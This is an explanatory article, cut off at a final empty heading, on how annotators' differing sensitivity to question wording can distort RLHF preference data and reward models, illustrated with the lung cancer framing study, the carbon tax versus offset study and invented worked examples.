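# Group-dependent framing sensitivity in human preference data

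## Preference data, reward models and framing effects

Group-dependent framing sensitivity is a difference between groups of people in how much, or in which direction, their answers change when a question is reworded. Survey researchers and psychologists have long studied such effects. These effects matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly on preference data (records of which model response people chose, or how they rated responses). The people who supply these judgments, called annotators, answer a question that has a specific wording and on-screen presentation. If rewording the question would change one group's answers but not another's, a model trained on the pooled answers may learn an effect of the wording as if it were something the first group values.

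The usual way of training on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's outputs by some criterion. Second, the designers combine the judgments where several people judged the same output. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any response. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but learn from the same comparisons, so they inherit any flaws in them.

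### From a click to a score

In an invented comparison, a user asks whether it is safe to drink a glass of wine while taking ibuprofen. Response A says in two sentences that one glass is fine for most healthy adults. Response B takes three paragraphs to explain the risk of stomach bleeding, list people who should abstain, and recommend asking a pharmacist. An instruction above the responses tells annotators to choose the "more helpful and honest" one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, used this wording for one of its annotation tasks.

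Anthropic's early interface had annotators compare two responses on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers reduced this scale to a binary signal before training the reward model, so a mild preference for A (3) produced the same signal as a strong one (1). Each training example consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and omits both the instructions given to the annotator and the annotator's identity. Outsiders can seldom recover this information because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

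The reward model has to turn a large heap of these triples into scores. Developers mostly do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for the purpose. Write $r(x, A)$ for the reward, or score, of response A to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator chooses A over B is then the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

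$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The model predicts that annotators will pick the short answer about 73 times in 100. A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 2 means about 88 in 100. Because only the difference matters, rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure.

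Training uses the formula to infer rewards from annotators' choices. For each triple, the developers compute the probability that the current reward model gives to the response the annotator chose, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the rewards above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the rewards to make the total penalty small. If 100 annotators judged this pair and 73 chose A, a model fitted to that pair alone would give A a reward about 1 higher than B's.

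*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this simple formula, including that a single number determines preferences and that judgments are independent across pairs, with "no annotator effects", and adds that practice often violates them. A pool in which 73 people firmly want A and 27 firmly want B produces the same gap in reward as a pool of 100 people who would each pick A 73% of the time. The reward depends only on the prompt and the response. Because the formula has no term for the question shown to annotators, any influence of that question on their choices is absorbed into the reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the same subject, lists the framing of the comparison among the things that a reward model combines into one number, along with helpfulness, tone, length and the annotator's culture.

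### What a framing effect is

A frame is a feature of a question's presentation that should not affect the answer, and a framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by changing the frame. In the standard example, from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people saw the outcomes as numbers of survivors, and others saw the same outcomes as numbers of deaths.

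| Of 100 patients | During or just after treatment | By one year | By five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, survival wording | 90 alive | 68 alive | 34 alive |
| Surgery, mortality wording | 10 dead | 32 dead | 66 dead |
| Radiation, survival wording | 100 alive | 77 alive | 22 alive |
| Radiation, mortality wording | 0 dead | 23 dead | 78 dead |

Each pair of rows contains the same facts, but in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of respondents favored radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording. (Other accounts give a smaller gap, probably because the experiment also varied whether the treatments were named and how life expectancy was presented, and those conditions can be pooled in different ways.) Tversky and Kahneman describe the result as a failure of invariance, the principle that different descriptions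 of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Nearly every theory of rational choice assumes invariance, as does anyone who reads a click as a report of what the annotator wants.

The study included 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. The effect appeared in all three groups, and Tversky and Kahneman note that it was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained students than among patients. So a framing effect can be large without depending on the group. If wording moved every group by the same amount, it would still distort preference data, but it would not create a disagreement between groups.

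Researchers distinguish equivalence frames, which describe the same facts in different words, as the survival and mortality figures do, from emphasis frames, which stress different considerations. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently depending on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or public safety. Someone whose judgment changes between the two descriptions has not obviously made a mistake, since each raises a real consideration that the other leaves out.

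Whether two wordings are equivalent is not always clear. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman counts such cases as equivalence framing only if the two wordings clearly ask the same question, which is debatable here. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that even logically equivalent phrases can convey different information. If speakers are more likely to use one phrase when some background fact holds, a listener who hears it has reason to think the fact more probable. For example, labeling ground beef "25% fat" instead of "75% lean" suggests that it is relatively fatty. Similarly, an annotator asked to choose the "less harmful" response may infer that the company is worried about harm and answer accordingly.

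The type of frame affects how much one can borrow from older research. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) cites a review of political communication experiments in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. A shift in such an experiment may mean that respondents had new reasons to weigh, so it is weak evidence that rephrasing alone would have changed their answers.

### Where wording enters preference data

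Wording can enter a comparison in five places: the question, the criterion it names, the scale labels, the layout and order of the page, and the text being judged.

Annotators could be asked different questions about the same output. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?", "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" The first is about the company's view, the second is about the public's, and the third calls for a decision. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed only the question they put to people who were comparing short stretches of play in a simple driving game. The choices shifted, but significantly only in some of the settings they tried. They also cite earlier findings that annotators sometimes override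 their own judgment when they believe their answers will shape a learning system, so a question that mentions the system's future behavior may influence their answers as well as clarify the task.

The criterion is the word in the instructions for the quality annotators should compare, such as "helpful" or "harmful". Bai and colleagues collected one dataset by asking annotators to choose the more helpful and honest response, and another by having annotators try to provoke bad behavior and choose the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly for one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other. The conversations also differed between the datasets, so the criterion can't explain the whole result, but "helpful" and "harmless" are not two names for general quality. Swapping one for the other changes the question, so it is closer to an emphasis frame than to an equivalence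 frame.

Designers of a rating scale choose how many points to offer, how to label them and whether to allow a tie. According to Lambert, the number of points and the tie option both change the data. An annotator who finds the two ibuprofen answers about equally good can say so on a five-point scale with a midpoint. On the eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, the same person has to favor one answer, and that choice counts as a full vote.

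Layout and order cover which response is on the left, what the annotator saw just before, and whether the page shows two responses or one with a thumbs-up button. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because researchers have not studied well how subtle changes affect users. Order can matter a great deal in surveys. In an old example that Druckman recounts, 36% of Americans said they would let Communist reporters work in the United States when asked only that question, but 73% said so when first asked about American reporters in Communist countries.

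Finally, how the responses are written may affect which one people prefer. Users of compar:IA, the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully, as *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges. The wording of the prompt may matter too, since rewording prompts changed harm ratings in a 15-person survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

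Evidence about one of these places does not automatically carry over to another. In the lung cancer study, McNeil and colleagues described the options in two ways but kept the request to choose a treatment the same. In the terms of preference data, they varied the text being judged. Whether a new instruction would change annotators' choices between two fixed responses needs a separate test. The driving-game experiment varied the instruction but did not use language-model responses.

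### Three things that look like disagreement

If 70% of annotators in one country choose the short answer A in the wine and ibuprofen example, but only 45% in another country do, the difference doesn't by itself show that annotators in the second country care more about safety.

That may be true. People there may value caution over convenience, and would do so under any fair wording of the question. This would be a difference in values, the kind that pluralistic alignment (training AI to reflect the differing values of many people) is meant to preserve.

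But the two groups may also have understood the question differently. Bai and colleagues let their annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If "helpful" suggests a quick answer in one country and a thorough one in the other, the votes will differ even between people who want the same thing from a chatbot. Coyne argues that vague instructions routinely produce this sort of mixture, with some annotators trying to guess the company's policy, some applying community standards and some giving their own opinions, and suggests that it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Survey methodologists would say that the question lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it does not measure the same thing in the same way in both groups.

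The remaining possibility is that the groups react differently to the wording. In this case, both groups understand the question alike and hold similar values, but one is more likely to choose the long answer when the question says "helpful and honest" than when it says, for example, "better". This is group-dependent framing sensitivity in the strict sense. It is easiest to imagine when people have no settled view about wine and ibuprofen and form one on the spot, which psychologists call a constructed preference.

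A dataset with only one wording cannot separate these explanations, because all of them predict 70% and 45%. Randomly assigning annotators to one of two equivalent wordings helps. The gap between the groups should persist if it reflects different values, but grow, shrink or reverse if it reflects different reactions to the wording. Different interpretations of the question are harder to detect because a new wording may also change them, so researchers have to check what annotators understood.

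In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) repeated the lung cancer experiment with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger effect than the original, with 81% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording. When asked to explain their choices, several students turned out to have read the running totals of deaths as separate groups and added them up, so that surgery killed 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 patients out of 100. The researchers then rewrote the figures as "22 more" and "34 more" deaths and tested new participants, of whom 73% chose surgery under one wording and 71% under the other. In that sample, much of the effect attributed for forty years to the words "live" and "die" appears to come from an arithmetic mistake that only the mortality wording made likely.

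## How one group's reaction to wording becomes a learned value

A reward model trained on the choices of Macchi and Zulato's students would have scored surgery 1.45 above radiation if they had all read the survival wording, and 1.39 below it if they had all read the mortality wording. These gaps are the log-odds of the shares choosing surgery, 81% and 20%, where the log-odds of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The Bradley–Terry formula converts a gap in reward into a probability, and log-odds do the reverse. On this scale, a wording's effect can be written as a separate term.

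### Values and wording in one sum

Suppose annotators from group $g$ compare responses A and B under frame $f$. Let $r_g(A)$ be the value that the group places on A apart from any wording, and let $e_{g,f}(A)$ be the amount by which the frame raises or lowers A's appeal to that group. Then

$$\log\frac{P_{g,f}(A \succ B)}{1-P_{g,f}(A \succ B)} = \big[r_g(A)-r_g(B)\big] + \big[e_{g,f}(A)-e_{g,f}(B)\big]$$

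The first bracket is the group's true reward difference, and the second is the frame's effect on A minus its effect on B. A framing effect is group-dependent when the second bracket differs between groups.

A frame that makes annotators equally more generous or more severe toward both responses doesn't affect their comparisons, because the choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With the earlier rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, a friendlier instruction that adds 0.8 to both leaves A's share at 73%, while one that adds 0.8 to A alone raises it to 86%. A shift that applies to every response would still affect the data if annotators rated one response at a time, for example with a thumbs-up button, because there would be no second reward to cancel it.

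The same subtraction works between groups. If a frame has the same net effect on two groups, the gap between their log-odds doesn't change, though their percentages may shift by different amounts. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds moves one group from 50% to 73%, but another from 90% to only 96%. A bigger shift in percentage points therefore doesn't by itself show that one group is more sensitive in the formula's sense.

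With a single wording, an analyst can estimate only the sum of the two brackets, because adding any number to the reward difference and subtracting it from the frame's effect leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For example, a group that chooses A 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41. It may value A more by 0.41 and be unaffected by the wording, or it may value B more by 0.85 and be pushed 1.25 toward A by the wording. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but would not show which explanation is right. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley–Terry training recovers the observed choice probabilities, or the closest fit that the model can represent, whatever process produced them.

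Researchers who infer preferences from behavior have known versions of this problem for years. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) lists framing effects among the systematic errors that can make an observer conclude that someone dislikes an option they prefer. A recent theorem by Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, covers people who learn from the results of repeated choices. For example, a user might perceive every success correctly but mistake 30% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then seems to work 65% of the time, so this user's choices match those of an unbiased user for whom it really does work 65% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user made them. The proof covers fixed biases of this sort, but the question is open for biases that depend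 on what the user already believes.

### Receive or avoid: an invented example

A developer could show annotators the short answer A and the long, cautious answer B about wine and ibuprofen, ask "Which would you rather receive?", and record their choice. Or the developer could ask "Which would you rather avoid?" and record the other answer as the preferred one. With only two answers and no ties allowed, avoiding one means getting the other, so both questions offer the same choice. But the word "avoid" may make some people think about what could go wrong, and so about the warning that A leaves out.

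In this invented example, group 1 prefers A 60% of the time under both wordings. Group 2 prefers A 60% of the time under "receive" and 30% under "avoid". The table shows the share preferring A and, in brackets, the reward difference a model would learn from that share.

| Annotators | "Receive" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 alone | 60% (0.41) | 60% (0.41) |
| Group 2 alone | 60% (0.41) | 30% (−0.85) |
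| Pool of 70% group 1, 30% group 2 | 60% (0.41) | 51% (0.04) |
| Pool of 50% each | 60% (0.41) | 45% (−0.20) |

Under "receive", the make-up of the pool doesn't matter. Under "avoid", the 70/30 pool still favors A, but barely: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. If the developer now recruits more people from group 2 so that both groups count equally, A's share falls to 45% and B wins. The result flips once group 2 makes up more than a third of the pool. No one's values have changed, but the developer would probably conclude that a more balanced pool prefers cautious answers, and would have no reason to suspect the question's wording.

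Training a separate reward model for each group, one proposal for protecting minority views, does not remove the problem. Pooling reduced group 2's shift from 30 percentage points to 9, and a separate model would restore the full shift. Group 2's own model would put A ahead by 0.41 under "receive" and B ahead by 0.85 under "avoid". The "avoid" model would correctly predict how group 2 answers that question, but a developer who compared it with group 1's model would see a sharp conflict of values, even though the two groups agreed exactly under "receive".

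Knowing who the annotators are solves a different problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least two types of user, no method can learn which response has the higher average reward across users without information about the annotators. In the example, group labels separate the pool's 51% into 60% and 30%, but they don't show how much of group 2's 30% is due to values and how much is due to wording.

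Developers nearly always ask which response is better, not which is worse. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) raises the possibility that this habit makes reward models more discriminating among positive words than among negative ones, which would be a drawback when the aim is to avoid harmful output. The models tested did not simply reverse their scores when the question asked about the "worst" thing instead of the "best". This result covers only reward models' scores, so it doesn't show how annotators, let alone different groups of them, would respond to the two questions.

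### From a small shift to a general rule

The dilution in the example follows a formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) derive in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* for a different influence, the stress that annotators may be under while they work. If a fraction $f$ of the annotations shifts by $\delta$, the pooled probability shifts by $f\delta$, which here is 0.3 × −0.30 = −0.09. Errors that point in all directions average out as a dataset grows, but a shift that always points the same way remains, and the reward model fits it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, but the arithmetic holds for any influence that moves part of a pool in one direction.

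The next stage of training can enlarge the shift. When developers train the language model to earn higher rewards, they usually penalize it for moving far from its starting behavior. In the ideal case, a change of $\Delta r$ in the reward difference multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Switching the 70/30 pool from "receive" to "avoid" changes the reward difference by −0.37. With a penalty strength of 0.2 (also invented), the odds of A against B fall to about a sixth of what they would be with "receive".

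A reward model also has to score responses that nobody compared. If group 2 marks down answers without warnings across hundreds of medical prompts, the model may learn to reward warnings themselves, even on prompts where the word "avoid" in the instructions would not have changed anyone's choice. The reaction to one word has then become a general preference for caution, which looks like something the annotators care about.

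### What randomizing the wording reveals

A developer who suspected that the question's wording affected the answers could assign the two wordings at random within each group. With enough annotators, the developer would find that switching from "receive" to "avoid" lowers group 2's share from 60% to 30%, a drop of 1.25 in log-odds, and leaves group 1's share unchanged. No amount of data from a single wording could show this effect.

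It is still not knowledge of what group 2 values. The experiment measures the difference between the effects of two frames, so several accounts fit group 2's answers equally well (the figures are rounded):

| Group 2's true reward difference | Effect of "receive" | Effect of "avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 | −1.25 |
| −0.85 | 1.25 | 0 |
| −0.22 | 0.63 | −0.63 |

In the top row, group 2 prefers the short answer, but "avoid" deters its members from choosing it. In the middle row, group 2 prefers the cautious answer, but "receive" makes that answer seem tedious. Even group 1's consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because both wordings may push its members toward A by the same amount.

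Knowing from psychology that a bias exists does not tell an analyst how strong it is in a given case or which people are more susceptible. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes this point about anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. Likewise, an analyst can be sure that "avoid" makes people cautious without knowing how strong the effect is or which people are more susceptible to it.

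Training on a mixture of both wordings gives an average that still depends on wording. If half of the 70/30 pool sees each wording, 55.5% prefer A and the learned difference is 0.22. If three quarters see "receive", it is 0.31. The developer chose these proportions and could have changed the figure again by adding a third wording. The average may still be useful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is reasonable to train on, if the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations and not from surface wording. Another option is to study only consistent choosers, who would choose the same response under both wordings, and draw no conclusions about the rest.

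The data alone can't justify choosing one wording over another. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators might have: extending the designers' judgments, giving evidence about some fact such as community opinion, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Some instructions are general enough to suit all three roles, but many fit one better than the others. A company that wants evidence of what users would enjoy has a reason to use "receive", while one that wants a representative panel to rule on acceptable risk has a reason to use "avoid".

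*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices show only the overall balance of opinion, not whether people held firm views, wavered, or had no preference but were required to choose. Asking the same annotators twice helps to separate these cases, though it is no substitute for varying the question. When annotators are split between firm opposing views, two different annotators disagree more often than one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer.

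That test would give the wrong result in the invented example. Suppose each member of a group chooses A with the group's probability, independently on each occasion. Under "receive", two annotators from the 70/30 pool disagree 48% of the time, and two answers from the same annotator differ just as often. Under "avoid", the figures are 50.0% and 46.2%. The test would count this 3.8-point gap as lasting disagreement between people, even though it appears under only one wording, because a stable reaction to a word repeats as reliably as a stable value.

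### The wording as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats influences like these as hidden context, which it defines as any information that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model does not receive. In the paper's main example, a chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions, and most of the customers who rate it have high incomes. The high-income majority would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. Income is the hidden context in this example, and the frame also fits the definition because it affects the choice but is left out of the training triple.

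Their central theorem states how standard preference learning combines hidden contexts. It ranks responses by Borda count, named after a voting rule from the 18th century. A response's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to another candidate response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short derivation. When the rewards fit the data as well as possible, they satisfy

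$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

The left side is how often $y$ wins in the data, and the right side is how often the rewards imply that it should win. Raising $r(y)$ raises the right side, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. It also assumes that the order in which the two responses appear makes no difference, which is itself an assumption about framing. Real reward models can't adjust each score separately, because they use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. They also note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice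 before training, which produces a different voting rule. In the receive/avoid example, that would turn both 60% and 51% into a win for A, and 45% into a win for B, so the wording effect would either disappear or reverse the label.

With two responses, Borda count favors whichever wins more than half the time. With three, the wording can change the winner in a less obvious way. A new hypothetical example adds response C, a one-line refusal to give medical advice, and uses a pool of 60 people from group 1 and 40 from group 2. Group 1 ranks the responses A, B, C under both wordings. Group 2 ranks them B, A, C under "receive" but B, C, A under "avoid", because A's missing warning then puts it below the refusal.

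| | Borda count under "receive" | Borda count under "avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| A (short) | (60% + 100%) / 2 = 80% | (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60% |
| B (cautious) | (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70% | (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70% |
| C (refusal) | 0% | (0% + 40%) / 2 = 20% |

No annotator switched between A and B, and 60% prefer A to B under both wordings. Yet the reward model ranks A first under one wording and B first under the other, because group 2's reaction to the wording changed how often A is preferred to C. A test that reworded only the comparison of A with B would show no effect.

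Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data, using comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected with separate instructions about helpfulness and harm. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and one on both, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. The conversations also differed between the halves, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of wording. But the results show that a reward model can average over two questions without any record of which one the annotators answered.

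The proposed remedy is to have the model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, and then to measure how much of the variation in scores the text explains. In one version of the method, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A low share is a warning that something outside the text influenced the annotators, but it does not identify what. If everyone answered the same question, a group's reaction to the wording would show up only as disagreement between annotators, just as a difference in values would.

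## Carbon tax or carbon offset, a label that affected parties differently

In the invented receive/avoid example, one group of annotators ignored a change of wording and the other reversed its choice. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, found a similar pattern among American consumers. In three studies with a total of 898 participants, people chose between two versions of the same product, one of which cost a little more because its price included a charge for carbon dioxide emissions. Some participants saw the charge labeled a "carbon tax", and others saw it labeled a "carbon offset". The label made little difference to Democrats but a large difference to Republicans and Independents (people who chose neither party).

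Hardisty, Johnson and Weber had predicted this, reasoning that a label's effect ought to depend on what people already associate with it. Republicans tend to think worse of taxes than Democrats do, so the researchers expected the word "tax" to put off more Republicans. They point out that most earlier studies of labels treated differences between people as noise. One exception, from 1997, compared chocolate bars labeled "20% fat" and "80% fat free". Women paid more attention to the fat content than men did, and the label influenced their choices more.

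### The same ticket under two names

The 245 participants included in the analysis of Study 1 first read about policies that raise the price of polluting products and spend the money on alternative energy or carbon capture. They then made four choices, about gasoline, flights, electricity and computers. In the flight choice, a round trip from New York to Los Angeles cost $345, or $352 with the carbon charge. The 337 participants in Study 2 made a single choice between two airline tickets. The table shows how many people in each party chose the more expensive option.

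| | Study 1, "offset" | Study 1, "tax" | Study 2, "offset" | Study 2, "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

In Study 1, the sentence introducing the charge gave a different reason for it under each label. The tax would make the price of an activity reflect its true cost to society, while the offset would make the activity carbon neutral. This was a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge, because participants may have responded to the reasons as well as to the labels. In Study 2, the explanations were identical except for the word "tax" or "offset", and the pattern was the same. The drop among Republicans was 32 points, compared with 40 in Study 1. The different reasons may explain some of that change, but so may other design differences, such as asking participants to write down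 their thoughts before choosing.

In Study 2, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in how often they chose the costlier ticket was 36 points with the word "tax" and 6 points with "offset". In log-odds, the scale on which a reward model learns, the gaps are 1.54 and 0.25. The label could also change the overall result. If Study 2 had the same mix of parties as Study 1 (38% Democrats, 37% Independents and 25% Republicans), about 62% of the whole sample chose the costlier ticket when it came with an offset, and about 44% when it came with a tax.

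Republicans were nearly as willing as Democrats to pay for an offset, so less concern for the environment doesn't seem to explain why they were much less willing to pay a "tax". A subset of 157 participants in Study 1 completed a standard questionnaire on environmental attitudes. The parties did differ in their attitudes, but controlling for them didn't remove the link between party and the label's effect.

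The researchers changed a word in the description of the ticket and kept the choice the same, much as McNeil and colleagues did in the lung cancer study. In preference data, the equivalent is a word in one of the responses. A reward model receives that word as input, so it might learn to score a response that recommends a "carbon offset" above one that recommends the same charge as a "carbon tax". A model trained on Republicans' choices would probably learn this preference much more strongly than one trained on Democrats' choices.

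### Query theory and the order of thoughts

Hardisty, Johnson and Weber explained their result with query theory, which holds that people construct preferences by asking themselves a series of questions about their options, such as "Why should I take the cheaper ticket?" and then "Why should I take the other one?" The first question usually brings more reasons to mind, because recalling them interferes with recalling answers to the second. The order of the questions can therefore affect which option a person finds more reasons to choose.

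The researchers proposed that people first consider whichever option sounds more attractive, which depends on the label. A carbon offset sounds good to most people, so they first think of reasons to pay for it. When the more expensive ticket includes a carbon tax instead, people who dislike taxes first think of reasons to buy the cheaper one.

In Study 2, participants typed their thoughts one at a time while considering the tickets, before they stated a choice. Afterward they marked each thought as supporting the costlier ticket, the cheaper one or neither. They listed 2.7 thoughts on average. To measure the order, the researchers found the median position in the list of each person's thoughts for the cheaper ticket, $M_c$, and for the costlier ticket, $M_e$. With $n$ thoughts in total, the score is

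$$\text{order score} = \frac{2(M_c - M_e)}{n}$$

For example, if someone lists two reasons for the costlier ticket and then one for the cheaper ticket, the median positions are 1.5 and 3, so the score is 2 × (3 − 1.5) / 3 = 1. If they list two reasons for the cheaper ticket and then one for the costlier ticket, the score is −1.

Under "tax", Democrats had the highest scores and Republicans the lowest, with Independents in between, meaning that Republicans tended to think of reasons for the cheaper ticket earlier. Under "offset", the parties did not differ significantly. The balance of thoughts for and against each ticket followed much the same pattern as the choices. Together, the order and balance of thoughts accounted for roughly half of the variation in people's choices.

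These results fit the theory, but the decision may instead have produced the thoughts, since people who have already decided against a tax may well think first of reasons against it. The thoughts also explained only part of the party gap. When the researchers added the order and balance of thoughts to their statistical model, the coefficient for party under "tax" fell from 0.82 to 0.59. They found no support for a rival explanation, that the word "tax" put Republicans in a bad mood. Within every party, people gave similar answers on a mood questionnaire whichever label they saw.

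In Study 3, the researchers tried to show with 316 participants that the order of thoughts affects the choice. They told half of the participants to list thoughts in favor of the costlier ticket first, and the other half to begin with the cheaper ticket. Most people tended to start with the costlier ticket anyway, but Republicans who saw the word "tax" tended to start with the cheaper one. When the instructions matched people's usual order, the party gap under "tax" appeared again, just reaching the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). When the instructions reversed that order, the parties did not differ significantly under either label.

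In Study 3, only 46% of the Republicans asked to use the reversed order, beginning with reasons to pay a carbon tax, did so, whereas all of those asked to begin with the cheaper ticket complied. The main analysis excluded people who had not followed the instructions. If a quarter of the participants were Republicans, as in Study 1, about 20 of them would have been asked to use the reversed order and about nine would have done so. Those nine may have been the Republicans who minded taxes least, which would shrink the party gap even if the order of thoughts had no effect. Study 3 therefore makes it more likely that order contributes to the effect of the label, but provides little evidence of how much.

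### Who would choose the same ticket under either label

Each participant in Study 2 saw only one label, so the researchers could not observe which individuals would have changed their minds under the other. The economists Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what the consistent choosers prefer from data of this kind, without knowing who they are. They make four assumptions:

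- Frame separability: the frame does not alter which option a person really prefers. If it did, it would be a relevant feature of the choice, as the season is when someone chooses between ice cream and hot chocolate.
- Frame exogeneity: the frame that a person happens to see is unrelated to how that person would choose under either frame. Random assignment guarantees this.
- The consistency principle: people who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
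- Frame monotonicity: if the frame changes people's choices at all, it changes them all in the same direction. In Study 2, this means that nobody would pay a carbon tax but refuse to pay for a carbon offset.

Under these assumptions, each party contains three kinds of people. A share $a$ would choose the costlier ticket under both labels, a share $b$ would choose the cheaper ticket under both, and the rest would pay for an offset but not a tax.

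Now consider someone who sees the word "tax" and still chooses the costlier ticket. This person can't be following the label, since label-followers take the cheaper ticket in that condition, so the person must be a consistent chooser who prefers the costlier one. By the same reasoning, anyone who sees "offset" and still chooses the cheaper ticket must be a consistent chooser who prefers the cheaper one. Write $Y(0)$ for the share choosing the costlier ticket under "tax" and $Y(1)$ for the share choosing it under "offset". Then

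$$a = Y(0), \qquad b = 1 - Y(1)$$

These shares come from different people, but random assignment allows both to stand for the whole party. Adding them gives the share of consistent choosers, $Y(0) + 1 - Y(1)$. The proportion of consistent choosers who prefer the costlier ticket is therefore

$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{Y(0)}{Y(0) + 1 - Y(1)}$$

Among Republicans, 26% chose the costlier ticket under "tax" and 42% chose the cheaper one under "offset". That makes 68% consistent choosers, of whom 26/68, or about 38%, prefer the costlier ticket. The same calculation for each party gives these results:

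| | Consistent choosers | Consistent choosers who prefer the costlier ticket | Possible share of the whole party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 98% | 63% | 62–64% |
| Independents | 74% | 50% | 37–63% |
| Republicans | 68% | 38% | 26–58% |

Among consistent choosers, the gap between Democrats and Republicans is 25 points, compared with 36 in a survey about a tax and 6 in a survey about an offset. Averaging the results for the two labels would give 42% for Republicans. Goldin and Reck note that splitting people evenly between two wordings this way pulls the result toward 50%, because half of those who follow the wording end up on each side.

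If a quarter of the participants in Study 2 were Republicans, each Republican percentage comes from about 42 people, and the 38% has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction from sampling alone.

The last column of the table covers the whole party, including people who follow the label, whose preferences the formula doesn't determine. The Republican share is 26% if none of the party's label-followers really prefer the costlier ticket, and 58% if all of them do. The Democratic share ranges only from 62% to 64% because few Democrats follow the label. The true gap between the parties could therefore be as small as 62 − 58 = 4 points or as large as 64 − 26 = 38.

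These limits extend beyond the gaps of 6 and 36 points in the two surveys because a label that reveals one party's true preferences may not reveal the other's. For example, if Democrats' answers about the tax and Republicans' answers about the offset reflect what they want, the gap is 4 points.

The estimates for consistent choosers also cover nearly all Democrats but only about two-thirds of Republicans. A developer who somehow kept only consistent annotators would face the same imbalance.

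### Does "tax" mean something different?

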